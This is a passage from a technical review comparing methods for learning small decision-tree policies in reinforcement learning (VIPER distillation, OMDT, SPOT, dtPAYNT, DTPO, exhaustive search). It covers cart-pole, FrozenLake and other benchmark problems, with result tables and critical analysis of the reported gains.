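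The depth limit could still account for part of the drop. In another 2021 experiment, on a road with potholes, Topin and colleagues describe a limit that forbids further tests once the agent has run a set number. Kohler and colleagues omitted this option because every action is available in every state of a standard MDP. An agent that cannot run a third test has less to learn than one that must learn from penalties not to run one. Nobody has yet published a rerun with that rule, or with MFEC, the only direct method that scored 200 in every original trial.

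Distillation is still a safer way to get a depth-2 tree for cart-pole than iterative bounding. It worked in both studies, and in 2026 it did so without a search over dozens of settings.

### Reading the trees

The 2026 trees are short enough to write out as rules. Angular velocity is in radians per second, and positive values mean the pole is turning right.

| Tree | Rule | Return |
|---|---|---|
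| Best from iterative bounding with DQN | Push left if angular velocity ≤ −0.16, otherwise right | about 160 |
| Best from iterative bounding with PPO | Push left if angular velocity ≤ 0, otherwise right | about 175 |
| Typical distilled tree | Push left if angular velocity ≤ 0.01, otherwise right | 185 |
| Best VIPER tree | Push right if angular velocity > 0.539; otherwise push towards the side the pole leans to | 200 |

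The DQN tree has two tests, but one is redundant. Its root compares the angular velocity with 0.467, but states between −0.16 and 0.467 get the same push as states above 0.467. Three of the four trees therefore follow the same one-test rule with slightly different thresholds. An example tree that Vos and Verwer trained directly with DTPO also has a single test of angular velocity, with the same threshold of 0.01 as the typical distilled tree.

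The one-test rule pushes the cart in the direction the pole is turning. A push to the right moves the bottom of the pole right while the top lags behind, which turns the pole left. Pushing right therefore slows a pole that is turning right.

The push is strong enough to do this at any permitted angle. In the standard software, the cart weighs 1 kg, the pole weighs 0.1 kg and is 1 metre long, and the force is 10 newtons. Under the equations of motion, each push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second. Gravity adds at most 0.07 per step, when the pole leans by the full 12 degrees. The agent can therefore always slow a falling pole, and a rule based only on the pole's rotation can keep it up for a long time. But because the rule doesn't use the angle, a slow lean can build up until the pole passes the limit.

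VIPER's best tree also tests the pole's angle. It usually pushes the cart towards the side the pole leans to, which brings the cart back underneath. This rule would fail on its own because the pole is still turning when it reaches the vertical and swings through to the other side. The agent can change direction only once per step, so it reacts slightly late and the swings grow. The test at 0.539 slows fast turns to the right. The tree has no matching test for turns to the left, but it doesn't need one, since weaker swings to the right lead to weaker swings back.

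None of the four trees uses the cart's position or velocity, and the 200-step cap helps to explain how they can succeed without them. A pole can hold a constant lean only if the cart is accelerating. For an average lean of 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree, the acceleration is about 0.1 metres per second squared. Starting from rest, the cart would travel about 0.8 metres in the 4 seconds of version 0, well short of the 2.4-metre limit, but about 5 metres in the 10 seconds of version 1, which would take it off the track. A tree with a perfect score on version 0 may therefore fail on version 1.

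### Trying every small tree

The comparisons so far show which small trees the algorithms found, but not whether better ones exist. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) presents a program, Broccoli, that checks this by searching through all trees up to a given size. Broccoli only has to run trees in a simulator and measure how long the pole stays up, so it needs neither a teacher nor the equations of the task.

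The user supplies a list of thresholds for each feature, so the number of possible trees is finite but enormous. With 20 thresholds for each of cart-pole's four features, there are 80 possible tests, and a full tree of depth 3 can take 80^7 × 2^8 forms, about 5 quadrillion.

The program skips most of the possible trees by examining how earlier trees behaved. Suppose a tree tests whether a feature is at least 1, and the lowest value that passed the test during the run was 2.3. With a threshold of 2, every state would have taken the same branch and the run would have been identical, so the program can skip to the next threshold above 2.3. It also abandons a run as soon as the tree can no longer beat the best one so far. Because it tries smaller trees first, it returns the smallest of the trees that perform best.

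Demirović and colleagues tested the program on three control tasks: cart-pole, mountain car and pendulum. In mountain car, a car has to reach the top of a hill, and in pendulum, the agent has to swing a hanging rod upright. In both, the best tree reaches the goal in the fewest steps. The table gives the average results of ten searches for trees of depth 2.

| Task | Time, one starting state | Time, 100 starting states | Trees run, one starting state |
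|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.22 seconds | 1.28 seconds | 49,000 |
| Mountain car | 0.21 seconds | 0.40 seconds | 20,000 |
| Pendulum | 3.19 seconds | 23.93 seconds | 126,000 |

Even without the skipping, the cart-pole search from one starting state ran 2.2 million trees in only 3.13 seconds. At this size, an exhaustive search on an ordinary computer takes far less computation than training a neural network for millions of steps.

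Searching for trees of depth 3 takes longer, and the times are less predictable. On cart-pole, the search took an average of 102 seconds with five thresholds per feature, 1,420 seconds with ten, 10 seconds with 15 and 287 seconds with 20. More thresholds sometimes shortened the search because they allowed a tree that balanced the pole for the experiment's maximum of 10,000 steps (50 times the cap in version 0), and the program could stop as soon as it found one.

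The guarantee covers only the trees, thresholds and starting states that the user supplied. A tree that is optimal from one starting state may drop the pole from another. Given 100 starting states, the program judges each tree by its worst run, but the guarantee still doesn't extend to other starting states. Coarse thresholds can also rule out good trees. In the examples in the extended version of *In Search of Trees* (2024), the cart-pole thresholds are 0.1 apart, so at most five tests of the angle are possible within the permitted range. The method also requires a small set of actions and a task with no randomness after the start, and its search time grows exponentially with tree size.

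Within those limits, the search can also prove that no suitable tree exists, which neither distillation nor reinforcement learning can do. On pendulum, it proved that no tree of the permitted size could reach the goal within 10,000 steps from some starting states, so the researchers narrowed the range of starting states.

Demirović and colleagues did not compare their trees with distilled ones, arguing that the other methods solve different problems. Their results still help show how small a tree can be. On version 0, one test is enough for about 185 points and two are enough for 200, as the distilled trees of 2026 show. Demirović and colleagues' search found trees with at most seven tests that last 10,000 steps from their given start. If a method needs dozens of leaves to reach 200 on cart-pole, the extra size comes from the method, not the task.

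## Exact optimisation against VIPER on thirteen small problems

In 2023, Vos and Verwer compared VIPER with OMDT, which searches for the tree of a given depth with the highest discounted return. They used 13 problems small enough to write out as complete tables of transitions and rewards. On seven of them, OMDT also proved that no tree of depth 3 could do better than the one it found. Nobody has yet compared distilled cart-pole trees with a tree known to be the best of its size.

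### How OMDT works

A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables, subject to constraints on other weighted sums of those variables. Any small MDP can be written this way if the policy is unrestricted. The usual version has a variable for the value of each state but none for the policy, so there is no simple way to require that the policy be a tree. OMDT starts from an equivalent version, the dual program, whose variables x(s,a) describe how often the agent takes action a in state s, with an action taken after t steps weighted by γ^t.

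The program maximises the sum of x(s,a) times the expected reward for a in s. It has one constraint for each state:

Σ_a x(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} P(s | s′,a) x(s′,a)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a) is the probability of moving to s after action a in s′. The agent must leave each state as often as it starts there or arrives there. In the four-cell grid world, for example, the best one-test tree gives frequencies of 0.25 each for the top-left and bottom-left cells, 0.4975 for the top-right cell and 99.0025 for the goal. The reward is 1 per step in the goal and 0 elsewhere, so the return is 99.0025.

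The other half of OMDT consists of variables that can only be 0 or 1. Each node has one variable for every possible test, and exactly one of them must be 1. Each leaf has one for every action, with the same rule. The chosen tests determine which way each state goes at each node. A further variable, π(s,a), equals 1 if the tree takes action a in state s. For a leaf at depth 3, the constraint that ties these together is

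(tests on the path that send s towards the leaf) + (1 if the leaf's action is a) − 3 ≤ π(s,a).

If s reaches the leaf and the leaf's action is a, the left side is 3 + 1 − 3 = 1, so π(s,a) must be 1. Otherwise the left side is 0 or less and the constraint has no effect. A last constraint, x(s,a) ≤ 100 × π(s,a), sets to zero the frequency of every action the tree does not take. The 100 is the highest frequency any action can have, 1/(1 − γ) with γ = 0.99.

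The 0-or-1 variables turn the linear program into a mixed-integer one, which can take exponentially long to solve. Vos and Verwer used Gurobi, a commercial solver that keeps the best tree found so far and an upper bound on the return of any tree. It computes the bound by solving easier problems in which some of the 0-or-1 variables may be fractions. Vos and Verwer counted a tree as optimal once its return came within 0.01% of the bound. A user can also stop the solver early and keep its best tree without a proof that the tree is optimal.

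The program grows with the number of states, from 328 variables for the smallest of the 13 problems to 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints for the largest. Unlike OMDT, the search from *In Search of Trees* doesn't need a complete model, but it can't handle the chance events that are central to most of these problems.

### The problems and the teacher

Three of the 13 problems are versions of FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes. Three are system-administrator tasks, in which networked computers crash at random, a crash makes neighbouring computers more likely to crash, and the agent can reboot one computer per step. In 3D navigation, a robot crosses a cube of 125 cells, each with its own probability of making the robot disappear. The other six are blackjack, a shop's stock orders, tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moves at random, a tiger chasing an antelope,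 the traffic lights at a crossroads, and an XOR problem designed to make greedy tree algorithms fail.

Vos and Verwer limited all trees to depth 3, which allows seven tests and eight leaves, and ran each method three times on a single processor core. They recorded OMDT's best tree after five minutes and after two hours. VIPER's teacher was the exact solution from value iteration, with exact Q-values, so where VIPER did worse than OMDT, a poor teacher was not the cause. Vos and Verwer later reran these problems with learned teachers and up to 16 leaves.

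OMDT was the only direct method in the final comparison. Vos and Verwer also tried the soft trees of Silva and colleagues, but left them out because they did no better than a random policy.

### Results at depth 3

The table gives mean normalised returns, calculated from discounted returns. A random policy scores 0 and the best unrestricted policy scores 1.

| Problem | States | Actions | VIPER | OMDT, 5 minutes | OMDT, 2 hours | Time to prove optimality |
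|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 315 s |
| Blackjack | 533 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 408 s |
| FrozenLake 4×4 | 16 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 2 s |
| FrozenLake 8×8 | 64 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 98 s |
| FrozenLake 12×12 | 144 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.68 | over 2 hours |
| Stock orders | 101 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 2,533 s |
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 | over 2 hours |
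| System administrator 2 | 256 | 9 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.58 | over 2 hours |
| System administrator, tree network | 128 | 8 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.70 | over 2 hours |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 9 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.43 | over 2 hours |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | 5 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.52 | over 2 hours |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1,219 s |
| XOR | 200 | 2 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50 s |

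After two hours, OMDT beat VIPER on eight problems, tied on three and lost on two. Vos and Verwer report 11 wins out of 13, counting the three ties as wins. Some of the differences are too small to mean much with three runs. On the second system-administrator task the methods are 0.01 apart, and on the tree network the gap is 0.13, with standard errors of 0.09 for OMDT and 0.04 for VIPER.

Most of OMDT's lead over VIPER comes from XOR, the tiger problem and the largest FrozenLake. Over all 13 problems, the average return is 0.83 for OMDT and 0.67 for VIPER. Without those three, the averages are 0.85 and 0.83. Distilling a tree with VIPER would therefore lose little return on a typical problem from this set, but there is some risk that the tree would be very poor.

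The result also depends on how long OMDT is allowed to run. After five minutes, OMDT was ahead on five problems and VIPER on seven. VIPER took 33 to 38 minutes on eight of the problems, mostly because evaluating its trees by running them is slow. On tic-tac-toe, where games are short, VIPER took 21 seconds to find a tree that OMDT could not match in two hours.

OMDT scored lower than VIPER there because its search ran out of time. VIPER's score shows that a depth-3 tree scoring about 0.80 exists, and OMDT would have found one at least as good with enough time. With depth limited to 2, OMDT found a tree scoring 0.61 in two hours, which is higher than its average of 0.43 at depth 3, even though the depth-3 limit also permits every depth-2 tree.

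### Wasted leaves on FrozenLake

The largest FrozenLake has 144 cells. The agent starts in the top-left corner. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/3. Vos and Verwer ran three policies 10,000 times each. The unrestricted optimal policy reached the goal in 92% of runs, OMDT's tree in 66% and VIPER's tree in 11%.

VIPER's tree used some of its eight leaves for the right-hand part of the grid. The teacher often goes there, so these leaves copy its decisions, but an agent that follows the small tree hardly ever gets that far. That left too few leaves for the left-hand part, where the tree sent the agent into holes. OMDT counts only the reward that the tree itself collects, so it gains nothing from correct actions in cells the agent doesn't reach, and its tree avoided those holes.

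VIPER's DAgger loop adds records from the states the student visits, but CART still has to fit both these and the older records with one small tree.

DAgger's guarantee helps little here because it depends on how closely the best tree within the size limit can copy the teacher. A depth-3 tree divides the grid into at most eight rectangles, far too few to copy a policy that steers around scattered holes.

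The bound on the lost return, uTε, is then useless. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so no policy can lose more than 1. If a single wrong action can lose that whole reward (u = 1) and an episode lasts 100 steps (T = 100), the bound exceeds 1 when the tree disagrees with the teacher more than 1% of the time (ε > 0.01). The bound therefore doesn't rule out a small tree failing completely, even with a perfect teacher and unlimited data.

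VIPER's scores at other depths support the explanation. On this grid, VIPER scored 0.30 with depth-2 trees, close to the proven optimum of 0.34. At depth 3, OMDT's score doubled to 0.68, but VIPER's fell to 0.19 and stayed there at depth 4. Extra leaves let a tree copy more of the teacher, but here that did not help the agent reach the goal.

Even a copy trained only on the states it visits could choose the wrong route. The teacher's action is best if the teacher also makes all the later moves, which a small tree may be unable to do. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in a slippery maze. The optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, but it passes through a staircase of walls that takes a depth-4 tree to navigate. The best depth-2 tree avoids the staircase and averages 13.3 steps. Its actions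 differ from the optimal policy's where the routes divide, so an algorithm that rewards agreement with the teacher would count this good decision as a mistake.

### The part played by greedy splitting

Vos and Verwer call the shortfall an inherent problem of imitation learning, but their experiment varies both the objective and the search method. OMDT maximises return using exact optimisation, whereas VIPER imitates a teacher and fits the tree greedily with CART.

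The XOR problem separates these causes. Its 200 states are random points in a square, and the correct action depends on which pair of diagonally opposite quarters contains the point. Every action sends the agent to a random state, so all policies visit the same states equally often and no leaves go to unreachable states. Each state has only one correct action, and every mistake lowers the return by the same amount. The tree that copies the teacher best therefore also has the highest return, and it needs only three tests. VIPER still scored 0.13 at depth 2, 0.34 at depth 3 and 0.90 at depth 4. All of this loss comes from greedy splitting, so a better tree-fitting algorithm inside VIPER would remove it.

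Both causes may apply on FrozenLake. To measure the effect of each, researchers would need to run VIPER with an exact algorithm for fitting classification trees. Several such algorithms existed by 2023, but Vos and Verwer ran VIPER only with its default settings.

### How much tree each problem needs

Vos and Verwer repeated the comparison at depths 1 to 4, again with two hours per run and three seeds. The next table shows the number of problems on which each method had the better score, compared to two decimal places, and each method's average score over all 13 problems.

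| Depth | OMDT ahead | Level | VIPER ahead | OMDT, average | VIPER, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The advantage of exact optimisation shrinks from depth 3 to depth 4 because a larger tree can match the teacher more closely, so imitation loses less return, and because the number of possible trees grows so fast that OMDT runs out of time more often. OMDT proved optimality on all 13 problems at depth 1, on ten at depth 2 and on seven at depth 3.

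The same scores show how deep a tree each method needed for a normalised return of at least 0.95. Both methods needed one level for blackjack and the stock orders, two for the traffic lights and three for 3D navigation. On the two smaller FrozenLakes, OMDT needed three levels and VIPER needed four. On XOR, OMDT needed two levels and VIPER did not reach 0.95 with four. Neither method reached 0.95 on the remaining six problems within four levels.

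Vos and Verwer describe OMDT's depth-3 trees as close to optimal on eight of the 13 problems, where scores range from 0.92 to 1.00. They conclude that in small environments people don't have to give up performance to get a readable policy. That conclusion is too strong for the other five problems, where scores range from 0.43 to 0.70. OMDT did not prove its trees optimal on any of these five, so better depth-3 trees may exist, and one certainly does for tic-tac-toe.

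For comparison, Vos and Verwer also used dtcontrol, a program that builds a tree as large as needed to reproduce a given policy exactly. Its trees always score 1 when they copy an optimal policy, but they are large. On 3D navigation, dtcontrol's tree had 68 tests, while OMDT's had seven and scored equally well.

The 68 tests reproduce one particular optimal policy in every state, and optimal behaviour can require far fewer. Vos and Verwer removed the states that no policy can reach, but an optimal agent may never visit many of the others. When Andriushchenko and colleagues also removed the states that the copied policy never reaches, dtcontrol's trees shrank considerably, some by a factor of five to ten. Even then, their own search found an optimal tree for the stock-order problem that was 16 times smaller than dtcontrol's. OMDT's depth-1 tree came close to optimal on that problem with a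 single test, scoring 0.99.

### SPOT: searching over the tree alone

Xiong and colleagues presented SPOT at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as a faster alternative to OMDT. It works in rounds.

1. Start with a random policy and calculate the value of every state under it.
2. Hold these values fixed, and find the tree whose actions give the highest total of immediate reward plus discounted value of the next state, summed over all states.
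3. Calculate the values again for the new tree, and return to step 2.

At the end, SPOT returns the best tree from any round. Fixing the values removes the links between states, so SPOT can calculate each state's contribution under a given tree separately, without considering how the agent gets there. The search in step 2 therefore branches only on the tests and leaf actions, whose number does not grow with the number of states, whereas OMDT's solver may also have to branch on variables for each state. To get an upper bound, SPOT uses the best tree for each state separately, out of those still under consideration. This calculation is quick and can run on many processor cores at once.

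Xiong and colleagues timed a single round at depth 3, solving the same problem with Gurobi and with their own search on ten cores. On a 4,093-state model of the FireWire connection standard, Gurobi took 11,528 seconds and their search took 15.9. On a 7,958-state model of a network protocol, Gurobi had not finished after 14,800 seconds, while their search took 42.6. These times do not measure how long OMDT and SPOT need to find a good policy, because SPOT needs many rounds and Gurobi was not solving OMDT's full problem.

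SPOT also gives up OMDT's guarantee. Each round can find the best tree for the old values, but the rounds may still converge to a poor tree. Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT converges to the optimum if a tree of the permitted size can represent an optimal policy, but small trees often can't. In the return experiments, they also adjusted only about half of the tree's parameters, chosen at random, in each round and stopped each round after five minutes.

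In theory, SPOT weights each state by how often the current tree visits it. In the return experiments, Xiong and colleagues took another shortcut and gave all states the same weight. A tree can then gain as much from a correct action in a state it never reaches as from one in a state it visits often. This may bring back the fault that Vos and Verwer found in VIPER.

The comparison of returns covered nine problems, with an hour for each method. A second version of SPOT started its search from the tree OMDT found in five minutes. Xiong and colleagues report one normalised return per problem, without a spread or the number of seeds.

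| Problem | States | OMDT, depth 3 | SPOT, depth 3 | SPOT from OMDT's tree, depth 3 | OMDT, depth 4 | SPOT, depth 4 | SPOT from OMDT's tree, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | −1.01 | −1.01 | −1.02 | −1.01 | −1.00 | 0.39 |
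| Tiger and antelope | 625 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| CSMA network, smaller | 1,038 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| CSMA network, larger | 7,958 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| FireWire | 4,093 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.64 | −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Wireless network, smaller | 2,954 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Wireless network, larger | 6,825 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

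Before rounding, plain SPOT beat OMDT on five of the nine problems at depth 3 and on seven at depth 4. Most of the differences at depth 3 were tiny, but at depth 4, where OMDT has more difficulty, SPOT had large leads on FireWire and the larger wireless network. Xiong and colleagues report percentage gains, which can mislead when the starting score is close to zero. For example, the 506% gain on the smaller CSMA network is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029, on a scale where the optimum is 1.

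The largest problem in the study has 7,958 states, but no method found a useful tree for it. The largest problem on which SPOT clearly succeeded was the wireless network, with 6,825 states.

Xiong and colleagues did not run VIPER, and their scores can't be compared with the VIPER scores from 2023. On tic-tac-toe at depth 3, OMDT scored −1.01 after an hour in their experiment, but −0.06 after only five minutes in Vos and Verwer's 2023 experiment. On the tiger task and the second system-administrator task, however, OMDT scored much higher in the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, so the two studies probably set up or normalised the problems differently.

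### Larger problems and smaller copies

Andriushchenko and colleagues' program, dtPAYNT, first solves a problem without limits on the policy, then checks whether a tree of the permitted depth can represent the solution. If not, it divides the possible trees into two groups and repeats the process for each. It discards a group if even the unrestricted solution for that group is no better than the best tree found so far.

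Andriushchenko and colleagues compared dtPAYNT with OMDT on 21 problems at depths 1 to 8, with 20 minutes per run. They took 11 of the problems from the 2023 study, leaving out tiger and XOR. The two programs did about equally well on the ten smaller problems, though OMDT was slightly better on the largest FrozenLake and the second system-administrator task. On the 11 larger problems, OMDT was not ahead at any depth. On three of these, dtPAYNT found trees within 1% of the optimum while OMDT barely improved on random play. The researchers also gave every problem an extra action that picks one of the others at random. This makes some trees smaller, because a leaf can indicate that any action will do.

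Within 20 minutes, dtPAYNT found optimal trees of at most eight levels for tic-tac-toe and the tree network, two of the six problems on which neither OMDT nor VIPER had reached 0.95 with four levels. But both trees had more tests than dtcontrol's exact copies, because dtPAYNT limits depth and not the number of tests. On the largest FrozenLake, dtPAYNT did not come close to the optimum even with eight levels.

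Exact search can also shrink a copied tree. For a network problem with 1.5 million states, dtPAYNT alone found no good small tree. Andriushchenko and colleagues then took dtcontrol's copy of an optimal policy, which had 236 tests, and used dtPAYNT to replace its branches one by one with smaller ones, checking the effect on the return. After 30 minutes the tree had 22 tests and a normalised return of 0.99. *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a method for problems too large for exact search. The method still needs a complete model of the problem, but the search starts from a good policy and removes the parts of the tree that contribute little to the return.

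## DTPO against VIPER with at most sixteen leaves

In 2024, Vos and Verwer published Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), a direct method that, unlike OMDT, needs only a simulator of the task. They compared it with VIPER on 17 problems, allowing each tree at most 16 leaves. VIPER had the higher average return over three seeds on ten problems, and DTPO on seven. Only six of these differences are large compared with the variation between seeds, and DTPO had the higher return in four of them.

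### How DTPO updates a tree

DTPO adapts PPO, the policy-gradient method from the cart-pole experiments, by putting a tree in place of the network that chooses the actions. During training, each leaf holds a probability for every action. The tree starts as a single leaf in which all actions are equally likely, and DTPO then repeats this round up to 1,500 times:

1. Run the tree for 10,000 steps, drawing each action at random according to the leaf's probabilities.
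2. Estimate the advantage of each action taken, which is how much better it turned out than expected in that state.
3. For each step, calculate new action probabilities that make the action more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative.
4. Fit a completely new tree to these probabilities.
5. Keep the new tree if it improves the training objective on this batch. Otherwise go back to the old one.

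The expected return in step 2 comes from a small neural network that estimates V(s) and learns from the same batches. At each step, the difference between what happened and what the network predicted is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward. The advantage adds up this difference and later ones with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a difference 11 steps later counts about half as much as an immediate one. DTPO then rescales the advantages in the batch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It uses the value network only during training, and the finished policy is just the tree.

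The training objective is the average, over the steps in the batch, of the advantage A multiplied by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the action taken. Step 3 moves the log probabilities along the gradient of this objective. If we treat each step separately and use Vos and Verwer's learning rate of 1, a step where the agent took action a with probability π(a) changes the log probability of a by (1 − π(a))A and that of any other action b by −π(b)A. DTPO then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

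This made-up first update for cart-pole uses a batch of six steps instead of 10,000, and each of the two pushes starts with a probability of 0.5.

| Angular velocity | Push | Advantage | New probability of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | left | +1 | 0.73 |
| −0.3 | right | −1 | 0.73 |
| −0.1 | left | +1 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | left | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | right | +1 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | right | −1 | 0.73 |

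In the top row, the logarithm for "left" rises by 0.5 and the logarithm for "right" falls by 0.5. This makes "left" e (about 2.72) times as likely as "right", so their probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27.

DTPO fits the tree with the regression version of CART, which chooses the split that minimizes the squared differences between the new probabilities and their group's average. Here it splits at an angular velocity of 0. The three steps below that all have 0.73, so their leaf gets 0.73 for "left". The three above it average 0.42. The objective rises from 0 to 0.26, so DTPO keeps the tree. In Vos and Verwer's cart-pole illustration, the first update similarly splits at 0.01, with a probability of 0.60 for "left" below it and 0.42 above.

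Every tenth round, DTPO also makes a rounded copy of the tree, in which each leaf always takes its most likely action. It measures the copy's return on fresh data and, at the end, outputs the best rounded tree. In the example, rounding gives "push left if the angular velocity is at most 0, otherwise right", the one-test rule that balanced the pole for about 175 steps in the 2026 experiments.

DTPO can change every test in every round, and the user fixes only the maximum number of leaves. It therefore doesn't fit well among the methods that fix the tree's structure before training, where Kohler and colleagues list it.

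### The comparison on 17 problems

Vos and Verwer used the 13 problems from their OMDT study and four control tasks. The control tasks were cart-pole with a limit of 500 steps; acrobot, in which the agent swings up the tip of a two-part arm; a version of pendulum with two actions (full torque left or right); and cart-pole swing-up, in which the pole starts hanging below the cart. They made 3D navigation easier by cutting the robot's chance of disappearing in each cell to a fifth, because no learning algorithm had succeeded on the original.

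VIPER copied DQNs that had trained for 10 million steps. Extracting the trees took about 4.7 million more, assuming episodes of 1,000 steps. DTPO used about 15 million steps, nearly the same as VIPER's total. A typical DTPO run took between 0.6 and 2.2 hours on one processor core, compared with 3.9 to 8.0 hours for VIPER. Most of VIPER's time went into training the DQN with software that Vos and Verwer had not optimised.

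The table shows ten of the 17 problems, with ordinary PPO networks for comparison. The returns are undiscounted and averaged over three seeds, with 1,000 test episodes each. The figure after ± is the standard error.

| Problem | VIPER | DTPO | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 367 ± 121 | 494 ± 6 | 306 ± 112 | 493 ± 4 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 444 ± 18 | 414 ± 52 | 599 ± 104 | 517 ± 171 |
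| Pendulum, two actions | −207 ± 56 | −628 ± 8 | −154 ± 4 | −149 ± 1 |
| FrozenLake 4×4 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.00 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.54 ± 0.17 |
| FrozenLake 8×8 | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.42 ± 0.23 | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.82 ± 0.01 |
| FrozenLake 12×12 | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.15 ± 0.10 | 0.64 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| 3D navigation | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 49.3 ± 1.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 53.2 ± 0.5 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.19 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
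| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 ± 0.02 | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.98 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
| System administrator, tree network | 4,843 ± 87 | 5,412 ± 112 | 4,840 ± 89 | 5,506 ± 14 |

By a common rule of thumb, a difference is probably more than chance if it is at least twice its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two methods' squared standard errors. On cart-pole, DTPO leads by 127 points, but the standard error of that lead is 121 because VIPER's trees varied so much from seed to seed. VIPER's lead on the middle FrozenLake also falls short of two standard errors.

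Six differences are clear, at nearly four standard errors or more. VIPER is better on pendulum and the largest FrozenLake, and DTPO is better on 3D navigation, the tiger problem, tic-tac-toe and the tree network. The standard errors are rough because there are only three seeds, so either method could do better in the other 11 comparisons in a larger experiment.

### How much the teacher matters

Vos and Verwer attribute the results to the type of learning behind each tree, with VIPER doing well where its DQN teacher does and DTPO doing well where policy gradients do.

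Four of the six clear results fit this explanation. On 3D navigation, the tiger problem and the tree network, PPO did much better than DQN, and DTPO beat VIPER. On the largest FrozenLake, DQN did better than PPO, and VIPER beat DTPO. The DQNs scored 0 on 3D navigation, so VIPER had only bad examples to copy. Sixteen leaves were enough for a good tree, since in 2023 VIPER found near-perfect trees with at most eight leaves for the harder, original version of the problem when it copied an exact solution.

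The largest FrozenLake is hard for policy gradients because the agent must cross many slippery cells before it gets any reward. DTPO and PPO learn only from what their current policy does, so if that policy rarely reaches the goal, they have almost nothing to learn from. DQN explores with many random actions during the first half of training and reuses stored experience, which probably helped it here.

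Both networks did well on pendulum and tic-tac-toe, so the type of learning can't explain why one tree method did much better. On pendulum, VIPER's trees averaged about −207 with at most 16 leaves, so DTPO scored −628 because it failed to find a good tree, not because small trees can't do better. On tic-tac-toe, VIPER lost almost a third of its teacher's score. It may have used leaves on positions that its own small tree rarely reaches, as it did on FrozenLake in 2023.

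VIPER's scores are close to its teacher's on most problems. On 12 of the 13 problems from the OMDT study, all except tic-tac-toe, its average is within two standard errors of DQN's, so copying into 16 leaves lowered the scores little. DTPO's scores follow PPO's less closely, which makes sense because DTPO doesn't copy a PPO network. For example, PPO scored −37 on the traffic lights and DTPO scored 26. On XOR, PPO scored 488 and DTPO scored a perfect 1,000.

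On 11 of the 17 problems, the better tree method is the one that corresponds to the better network. Chance would produce at least 11 such matches about one time in six, so this count alone is weak evidence for the link. The large differences on problems such as 3D navigation are more convincing.

The experiment therefore tests DTPO against VIPER with a DQN teacher, a narrower comparison than direct learning against distillation. VIPER can also copy a PPO network, and PPO scored 493 on cart-pole, 53.2 on 3D navigation and 1.00 on the tiger problem. Training both kinds of network and copying the better one might have erased DTPO's lead on all three, but Vos and Verwer did not try this. Their DQN teachers were also weak on cart-pole, averaging 306 steps out of a possible 500.

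However, VIPER can produce a poor tree even from a good teacher. The dissertation *Decision Tree Learning* (Vos, 2025) compares VIPER with a variant called DT-PPO, which refits the tests only every tenth round and adjusts just the leaves in between. All trees had a maximum depth of 4, and each score is the best of three seeds. On XOR, VIPER's teacher scored 1,000 but its tree scored only 509. In the 2024 experiment, with 16 leaves and no depth limit, VIPER averaged 997, probably because its trees could grow deeper on one side to make up for a bad early split.

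### Whether the trees beat the networks

Vos and Verwer report that a tree method outperformed both neural networks on four of the 17 problems. The averages show this, but the margins are tiny.

| Problem | Better tree method | Better network | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | DTPO, 493.75 | PPO, 492.62 | 1.13 | 7.62 |
| FrozenLake 8×8 | VIPER, 0.85 | DQN, 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
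| System administrator 1 | VIPER, 1,709.39 | DQN, 1,707.63 | 1.76 | 6.08 |
| XOR | DTPO, 1,000.00 | DQN, 996.69 | 3.31 | 3.31 |

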